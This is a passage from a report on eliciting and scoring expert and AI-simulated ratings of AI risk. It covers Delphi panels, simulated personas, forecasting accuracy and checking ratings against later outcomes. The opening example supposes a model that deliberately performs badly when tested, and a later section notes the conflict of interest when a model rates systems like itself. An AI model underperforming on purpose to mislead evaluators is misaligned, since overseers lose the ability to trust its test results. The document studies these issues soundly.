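Dependence between claims can make a case look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose ten claims all rest on tests, and the only doubt about each is a 1% chance that the model deliberately performs badly when tested. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives about a 10% chance that at least one claim fails, but the actual chance is 1% because all ten share the same doubt.

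Assuming that sources are independent is more dangerous when one backs up the other, so that the case fails only if both are wrong. If a survey and a test each have a 10% chance of misleading the company, the chance that both do is 1% if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if the same cause would mislead both. The organiser should therefore list common causes as separate doubts, and ask how likely the second source is to be wrong if the first one is.

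The chance that an argument fails also differs from the chance of harm. METR thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish a very low risk, but agreed that the risk was very low. In the example, the argument has a 32% chance of failing, so if a failure led to a catastrophe 1% of the time, the risk would be about 0.3%. Anyone who sets a threshold for a safety case should therefore state whether it limits the chance of harm or sets a minimum confidence in the argument.

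Suppose half of the panel puts the doubt about partial automation at 2% and the other half at 40%, and the company requires 80% confidence. The first half is then 84% confident that the argument holds and the second half 51%, so only the first half would approve the release. The average of 68% is below the requirement, but the disagreement is more useful because it shows that the company should investigate how much partial automation speeds up research. METR's autumn assessment addressed that question directly, though only after many more models had come out.

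When nobody can settle such a doubt in time, the company needs a rule chosen before it sees the ratings. METR's reviews use categories instead of probabilities. An issue is "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, and METR found no critical issues in February's report. A company could let a fixed minority of its panel, such as a quarter, delay a release by rating a doubt critical and naming the evidence that would resolve it. This would sometimes delay a safe model, but the decision would no longer depend on whether the average was 79% or 81%.

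## Using language models as raters

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and by then the AI model under review may have a successor. For its cyber risk models, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to rate 50 combinations of risk factor and AI ability per round, which covered only one of the nine risk models. Several research teams have therefore put such questions to language models instead. A simulated version of the malware pilot took five minutes and cost USD 1.69.

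### How a simulated panel works

Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz set out a full procedure in *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026 and later expanded:

1. The organiser writes a briefing with the question, the evidence and any baseline, as for a human panel.
2. The organiser gives each of five copies of a language model a persona, a short description of an expert to imitate. The cybersecurity personas were a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
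3. Each copy answers alone, with a number and written reasons.
4. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of answers and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone or recommending a number.
5. Each persona reads the summary and confirms or revises its answer.
6. The organiser averages the final answers.

The personas are meant to add variety, since a model given the same prompt five times tends to give nearly the same answer. Unlike a person, a model can answer each question with no memory of the previous one. This removes the effect of question order, but its answers to related questions may then contradict each other.

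### Three tests

Nobody can check a rating of real-world harm directly, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any good rater should pass. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded.

Lorenz and Fritz first hid known benchmark results and had the panel estimate them. For Cybench, the panel saw descriptions of 16 AI systems and the scores of 15, and estimated the missing score. Across Cybench and two similar benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.87 to 0.95. Lorenz and Fritz call this calibration, but a rater who was always 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1. The later version of the paper also reports the errors, which on Cybench averaged 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. The panels answered only once in this test, so it didn't measure whether the discussion round helps.

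Part of the success came from patterns in the numbers. On BountyBench, a benchmark for finding and fixing real security flaws, simply guessing the average score for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79.

Lorenz and Fritz then varied the information they gave the panel. The correlation on Cybench was above 0.85 with all the information, but fell to about zero when they removed the names and descriptions of the AI systems and the benchmark. Most of the gain came from telling the panel which AI system it was rating.

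The last comparison was between the simulated panels and the two human groups from the malware pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates and differed from group A by 12.8 points.

### What the tests leave out

The 5.0-point gap doesn't show that the panel is accurate, because agreement with people is a merit only where the people are accurate. A panel that close to group A must be at least 11.6 points from group B, and nobody knows which group was right, if either was.

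The models might also have memorised some answers. Lorenz and Fritz first argued that the near-zero correlation without names ruled this out for Cybench, which is older than both models. But a model that had memorised the scores would need the names to use them, so its correlation without names could also be near zero. The later version of their paper has better evidence against memorisation. When asked for the Cybench scores with no other information, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, far more than with the briefing.

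The malware pilot's results could not have been in the models' training data, which ended before the pilot was published. They may well be in a newer model's training data, since the pilot's report includes every estimate. Anyone who repeats the comparison with a current model will have trouble telling whether it reached similar estimates independently or memorized the pilot's.

The largest gap is between predicting a benchmark score and estimating harm. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted benchmark scores about equally well. Lorenz and Fritz then asked both models the questions that SaferAI's nine experts had answered about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The table shows the median answers for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task, with their product in the last column.

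| Rater | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | About 8,400 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | About 157,500 |

The two simulated panels' estimates differ by a factor of about 19, although both panels named the same limits on criminals, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Their success on the benchmarks does not show which estimate to trust.

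Giving a model different personas does little to make up for its errors. On the ransomware questions, answers from the same model with different personas differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round, while answers from different models with the same persona differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4. If the errors of five personas have a correlation of 0.9, the panel provides only as much information as 1.1 independent raters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that two small experiments with multiple personas found little or no improvement, and recommends combining models from different developers.

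Reading the summary can also make an estimate worse. On the question about average ransoms, which most personas misread, one Opus 4.1 persona started from the right figure and answered USD 575,000. After reading that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest, it cut its answer to USD 275,000. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its answer and explained the misunderstanding.

### Simulated experts in the cyber risk models

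SaferAI had its simulated experts rate the ransomware model too, so their answers can be compared with those of the nine people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes five personas, all run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each answered only once, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

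The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems that nobody has seen, but the simulated experts did not. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a smaller uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt said that such an AI could solve the easier ones too.

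In two scenarios, the simulated ratings implied that current AI reduces the risk, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause attackers some trouble and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline. For example, suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely USD 1 million, with a range of 0.5 to 10 million. A standard formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives USD 2.4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to USD 1.1 million but gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5 million, the average falls to USD 1.1 million. The risk model then shows damage falling by about half, even though the simulated expert meant that AI makes attacks slightly worse.

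### How well language models forecast

There is much more evidence about how well language models forecast ordinary events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from earlier in 2026, found that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 points, or about a year of model progress. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark.

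The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

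Live contests avoid this problem because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

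Most of these contests use clear questions whose answers are known within months. Ratings of AI risk usually answer conditional questions, such as how likely criminals would be to succeed if they had a certain model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it is also still unknown whether the models' accuracy extends to vague, long-range questions.

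Human and AI forecasters are both particularly weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Asking a model to adopt the view of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help much. According to Astral Codex Ten, institute staff said that the model raises all its AI-related numbers without working out what the view implies. An organiser therefore can't simulate two opposing camps of experts to learn what they would say.

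### Sharing the work between people and models

In a hybrid design, people give the ratings and a model does some of the organiser's work. The model can summarise hundreds of written comments between Delphi rounds, which would otherwise take the organiser days. But a summary can mislead the panel. In the ransomware case, the summary that reached the Opus 4.1 persona marked that persona as an outlier, and the panel lost its only correct reading. With human raters, the organiser should let each person check that the summary states their argument correctly before everyone else sees it.

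People can also use a model to help them make their own estimates. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, which is much older than current models, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. But if everyone on a panel uses the same model, their errors will become more alike.

SaferAI worked in the opposite order, with one cybersecurity expert reviewing the simulated experts' numbers. This saves the most time, but seeing the model's numbers first can anchor the reviewer. To reduce anchoring, the organiser can ask the reviewer to estimate a random sample of the quantities before seeing any of the model's answers.

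### When a model rates its own kind

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to define the current state of the art, then used the same model to supply the estimates. The model was in effect rating how much a system as capable as itself would help criminals, a position that would give a company employee an obvious conflict of interest. Its estimates of quantities were mostly lower than people's.

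The low ratings don't prove bias, since GPT-5.1 also gave fairly low ratings on the same ransomware questions and Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, gave very high ones. But a developer decides how its models are trained to talk about their own abilities and risks, and outsiders can't see all of that training. Bias is a greater concern when a model grades its own developer's safety practices, because those grades involve value judgements that the company may have trained into the model.

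Hiding the names of the model and company would reduce the conflict of interest, but the panels in *Scalable Delphi* needed descriptions of the AI systems to predict their scores. Leaving models made by the developer under review off the panel is simpler. To measure the bias, an organiser can have a model grade the same safety policy under two company names and compare the results.

### When to use simulated raters, and how to check them

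Simulated and human estimates of total risk have differed by a factor of ten, so a reasonable rule is to rely on simulated raters alone only if a result ten times higher or lower would lead to the same decision. If a company accepts up to USD 500 million of expected damage a year and the simulated panel estimates USD 2 million, human experts are unlikely to change the decision. If the panel estimates USD 100 million, the company needs human experts to estimate at least the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage per attack.

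Simulated raters can also help prepare a human panel by exposing ambiguous wording, as they did with the ransom question, and by showing which of a risk model's numbers most affect the total. They can update old ratings between human panels. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.1 repeat an earlier expert study of sea-level rise with newer ice-sheet measurements added, and its median estimates fell by 11–28%.

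Whatever the use, the organiser should make a few checks:

- Run models from at least two developers and publish their answers separately from each other and from any human ratings. The gap between them is a better sign of uncertainty than the spread among personas.
- Ask some seed questions about events after the models' training data ends. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work.
- Change the evidence and see whether the answers move in the right direction. A harder task should never produce a smaller uplift.
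- Have people rate a random sample of the questions independently.
- Read some of the models' reasoning logs as well as their stated reasons. The Opus 4.1 personas' misreading of the ransom question appeared only in the logs.

The organiser should also save the prompts and the exact model version, so that others can repeat the exercise. This is easiest with an open model, because the organiser can store it. In the benchmark test, the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 had about the same Brier scores as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the open models are newer than the benchmarks, and their training data may have included some of the results.

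## Checking ratings against what happened later

In January 2028, anyone with 100 sets of accounts can check the answers to the bookkeeping question. Most ratings of AI are harder to check because they name no date, depend on a condition that may never hold, or concern a harm too rare to count.

### Which ratings can be scored

| Rating | Example | What scoring it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | The best score on a mathematics benchmark at the end of 2026 | Waiting until the date |
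| Conditional rating | The chance that criminals succeed if a model can solve every Cybench puzzle | The condition has to come true, and someone has to observe the criminals |
| Uplift | How much faster programmers work with AI | A trial with a comparison group |
| Chance of a rare harm | A 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Hundreds of similar ratings |
| Level or grade | A C+ for safety practices | A separate outcome that ought to go with better grades |

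Some questions can be checked on a set date, but only against someone's opinion. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will count as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. In its 2022 tournament, the institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Forecasters do well on such questions by predicting what the judges will say, which may differ from what AI will do.

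The rated company can also control the outcome. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in some area. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

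### Scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, the usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 5% scores 0.90 (0.95²) and a forecast of 25% scores 0.56 (0.75²). If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.06. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The rule rewards honesty. If a rater believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the score they should expect is:

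expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The rater can't change the first part, and the second is zero only if they state what they believe. A rater who believes the probability is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20%, 0.20 by saying 0%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very rare events. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.9998, although the second probability is a hundred times lower. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it separates the two forecasts more, at 4.6 and 9.2. It also gives an infinitely bad score to a rater who says 0% and is wrong, so some organisers set a minimum allowed answer.

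Ranges are scored with a different rule. Suppose a rater states a value and gives the truth a 90% chance of being below it. If the truth turns out higher, the penalty is 0.9 times the difference, and if it turns out lower, the penalty is 0.1 times the difference. A rater whose value for a benchmark score is 60% gets a penalty of 19.8 points if the true score is 82% and 2 points if it is 40%. For a median, the multiplier is 0.5 in both cases. The organiser adds up the penalties for all the values the rater gave. Parry and colleagues used a rule for ranges, the S-score, to rank their respondents on 12 questions about the laboratory trial of AI help for novices.

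A level or grade does not state a probability, so the organiser cannot score it as a probability forecast. The organiser can instead check whether higher ratings go with better outcomes, by comparing every pair of rated companies or systems and counting the pairs in which the one with the better grade also did better afterwards. Uninformative grades will get about half of the pairs right, but in a small sample they can do much better by chance. For example, five companies make ten pairs, and uninformative grades would get at least eight of them right about 12% of the time.

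A panel's forecast score should be compared with the scores of simple baselines. Two easy ones are to predict that nothing will change and to predict that the current trend will continue. If the panel doesn't score better than these, its members' knowledge has not improved the forecast.

### Forecasts of test scores

In one of the oldest dated forecasts, the OECD's experts expected AI to solve the whole literacy and numeracy tests for adults by 2026. The OECD reported that AI at the time could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. Running a current system on every question, including those with pictures, would test the forecast directly. The indirect evidence favours the experts, since AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and adult numeracy questions are far easier. But Olympiad problems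 don't involve tasks like reading a price label in a photograph. The forecast is also ambiguous, because "solve" could mean every question or nearly every question, and "by 2026" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

The 2022 tournament asked more precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, it reports how much probability each group gave to the result that occurred:

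| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these would have average Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The comparison is rough, because each benchmark question had a range of possible results and nobody could have given 50% to every result. But both groups clearly expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

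Forecasters in the 2025 survey did better. Most had come through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the best scores at the end of 2025 were:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
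| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of the forecasters knew of better results than the score at the time shows, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. That model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench Verified score to 71.7%.

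The large miss was on Cybench, the benchmark used in the malware pilot. The forecasters' written reasons suggest two causes. Some felt the puzzles were hard and relied on that instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what companies would publish as much as what AI could do, and the question didn't separate the two.

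The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's early forecasts soon proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert forecast a score of 33% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2030. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. Todd, a writer on AI who sat on the panel, had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

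Todd blames two mistakes for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd chose numbers halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% on a steadily improving benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The panel's low forecasts were harder to excuse in spring 2026, when the trend was well known. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person needs. The longest such task when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3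 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. If the figure doubles every seven months, as the equivalent figure for 50% success had been doing, it will reach eight hours early in 2027.

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

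The expert panel's question about the same achievement makes its members look much better. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although the event came 14 years before the deadline. Raters lose no points on a question with a single distant deadline for expecting the event much too late, but they do if they are asked for the years by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening.

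### Forecasts of practical benefit

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether AI helps people as much as they expect. METR paid 16 experienced programmers USD 150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in software projects they already knew well. For every task, the programmer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

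Becker and colleagues also described the experiment in detail to economists and machine learning experts and asked them to predict the result.

| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes | A task of 100 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
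| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown has a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. All four estimates were in the wrong direction, and after months of working with and without AI, the programmers still believed it had saved them time. Staff surveys at AI companies, including the polls behind Anthropic's 12x figure, rely on the same kind of impression.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and people with that much experience of their code have less to gain from a tool that lacks that background. The projects were also large and had strict standards. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, and it provides little evidence about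 newer models.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools in a study that began in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who joined held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. METR had also cut the pay to USD 50 an hour. The data therefore left out people and tasks with the most to gain from AI.

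The programmers' forecasts were still somewhat informative. TFD (2026) reanalysed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%, but 12% for tasks that programmers had expected to go much faster with AI. People who are poor at estimating the size of a benefit may still be able to tell where it is larger. An organiser can therefore ask raters to rank tasks or attack steps, then measure a few of them to set the scale.

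In at least one later study, METR compared two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. With this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back tasks. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next, and the study covers a single task.

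Predictions about the laboratory trial erred in the same direction as the predictions about programmers. The trial, by the nonprofit Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 language models.

| Group | Forecast of success with internet only | Forecast of success with language models |
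|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two success rates represent about five people and four people, so chance affects them strongly. With four successes among about 77 participants, the true rate for novices with language models could plausibly be as high as 13%, which is still less than half the median forecast but close to the superforecasters' figure. An organiser who scores raters against a small trial should allow for this noise before declaring one group better than another.

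### Whether the errors run one way

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise and, in the two trials, overestimated AI's practical benefit. One explanation for both errors is that AI companies can train their models to do benchmark tasks, which are well defined and give quick feedback, but success in a laboratory or a large software project also depends on manual skill, unwritten rules and time spent checking the AI's work. Forecasters who use benchmark scores to predict practical benefit overlook these obstacles.

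The pattern has exceptions. The 2025 survey's forecasters, who were unusually bullish about AI, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of USD 16 billion by the end of that year. The actual figure was USD 30.4 billion. One reason for the gap was that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of USD 4.7 billion, while Epoch AI calculates that revenue was already about USD 6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, so even with the right baseline they would have forecast at most about USD 19 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, however. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

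Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2x, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x. Programmers at an AI company use better models than programmers in the 2025 trial did, and can choose work that suits them.

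Timing may explain part of the optimism about benefit. Both trials tested AI from the first half or middle of 2025, and METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. The forecast of a 24% time saving may therefore have been about a year early, which is a smaller mistake than misunderstanding how AI helps people. Only repeating the trials can show which mistake the raters made. The laboratory forecasters have predicted that if Active Site repeats its trial in 2026 with newer models, 7% of novices with language models will succeed, rising to 11% in 2030.

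Repeated revisions in the same direction can also be a sign that a panel's ratings are consistently too high or too low. If forecasters already use all the evidence they have, nobody can predict whether their next revision will go up or down. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, members of the expert panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The rises are small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. But if the same panel revises upward again next year, that would be a reason to think its latest figure is also too low.

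### Whether expertise helped

Across all 38 scored questions from the 2022 tournament, which also covered climate technology and weapons, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score matched that of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, that nothing changes or that trends continue, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast of all participants was much better than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

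The experts' lead on the AI questions looks less impressive next to their record on climate technology:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | USD 3.50 | USD 4.50 | USD 7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate where technology moved fast and less accurate where it moved slowly. The same tendency can explain the results of the laboratory trial, where language models made no measurable difference and the superforecasters, who expected the smallest difference, came closest. A group's accuracy on a handful of questions may therefore mostly reflect whether its general expectations about change suited those questions.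 To measure knowledge, an organiser needs some questions on which the cautious answer is right and others on which it is wrong.

Superforecasters seem to have adjusted their forecasts. In the spring 2026 survey, their median date for eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median, and their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Similarly, accuracy on near-term questions in the tournament was unrelated to people's views of the long-term risks. We can't tell from either result who is right about the long term.

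### How the choice of questions changes the record

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only one of those five, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code. Todd reviews the same period and concludes that almost everybody underestimated AI and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

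Both can be right, because they selected and scored forecasts differently. The ledger collects bold claims, which are more likely to fail, and scores each as a hit or a miss on its stated date. Todd looks mainly at surveys and asks how late a prediction came true. He finds that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late is therefore a miss in the ledger but a fairly good forecast by Todd's standard.

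Selecting forecasts after the event distorts the record even more. Suppose a rater gives a 10% chance to each of ten possible breakthroughs, and one of them happens. The rater was perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.09. But an article about the breakthrough will report only that 10% forecast, which scores 0.81 by itself, and the other nine will go unreported. The Millennium Prize forecasts may have been affected somewhat by this kind of selection, although it can't explain a median date as far off as 2054.

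Early scoring also makes forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. A forecast that AI won't reach a milestone before 2040 can be proved wrong as soon as AI reaches it, but a forecast that AI will reach it by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030. In the first years after a survey, most of the forecasts that have clearly failed will therefore be forecasts of slow progress. The remaining tournament questions and the expert panel's 2030 questions will give a fairer picture.

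Finally, misses on several benchmarks should not count as separate mistakes, for the same reason that seed questions about one model carry less information than unrelated questions.

An organiser can avoid most of these problems by publishing a list of the questions to be scored as soon as the ratings come in. For each question, the list should give the scoring date, the source that will settle it and the simple rule the ratings will be compared with. The later report should cover every question on the list, including those where nothing happened and those nobody could settle.

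### Ratings of risk

There is much less evidence on the accuracy of risk and safety ratings, partly because few are tied to a specific outcome. Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels are an exception. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

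The miss on biological and similar threats shows how much a forecaster's score depends on which outcome is used to check it. Many forecasters doubted that models would give real help to people with only basic training. They lost points when OpenAI raised its rating to "high", a level that covers such help. In the Active Site trial, however, novices with models from mid-2025 did no better than those without. OpenAI rated different and partly newer models, and a company may raise a rating as a precaution before anyone has observed such help, so a forecaster could have been wrong about OpenAI's decision but right about the novices.

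Two studies together allow a rough check of a conditional risk rating. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

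Based on their own answers, the experts should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. The survey by Parry and colleagues, which began after that result, put a very similar question to a different panel that included experts and superforecasters. The median estimate was still 0.3%, and it was 0.2% after the respondents had seen the laboratory results.

The second panel may have known less about the virology test or thought less of it. Questions like "what if AI could do this?" may also make people imagine a more dramatic world than the one in which AI actually passes the test. If so, conditional ratings overstate how much a new ability raises the risk, and a company shouldn't base a threshold on them without asking the panel again once AI has the ability. The first study's main advice, that safeguards could bring the risk nearly back to normal, also relies on conditional ratings.

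The malware pilot's estimate of 40–65% also assumes a model that can solve all of Cybench. The best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025, much closer to that condition than when the experts met. But a high score doesn't test their estimate of how often criminals who have already broken into a company with a phishing attack would succeed with malware. Police and security firms mostly see the attacks that succeed, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the failures, so the 25% baseline is an estimate too.

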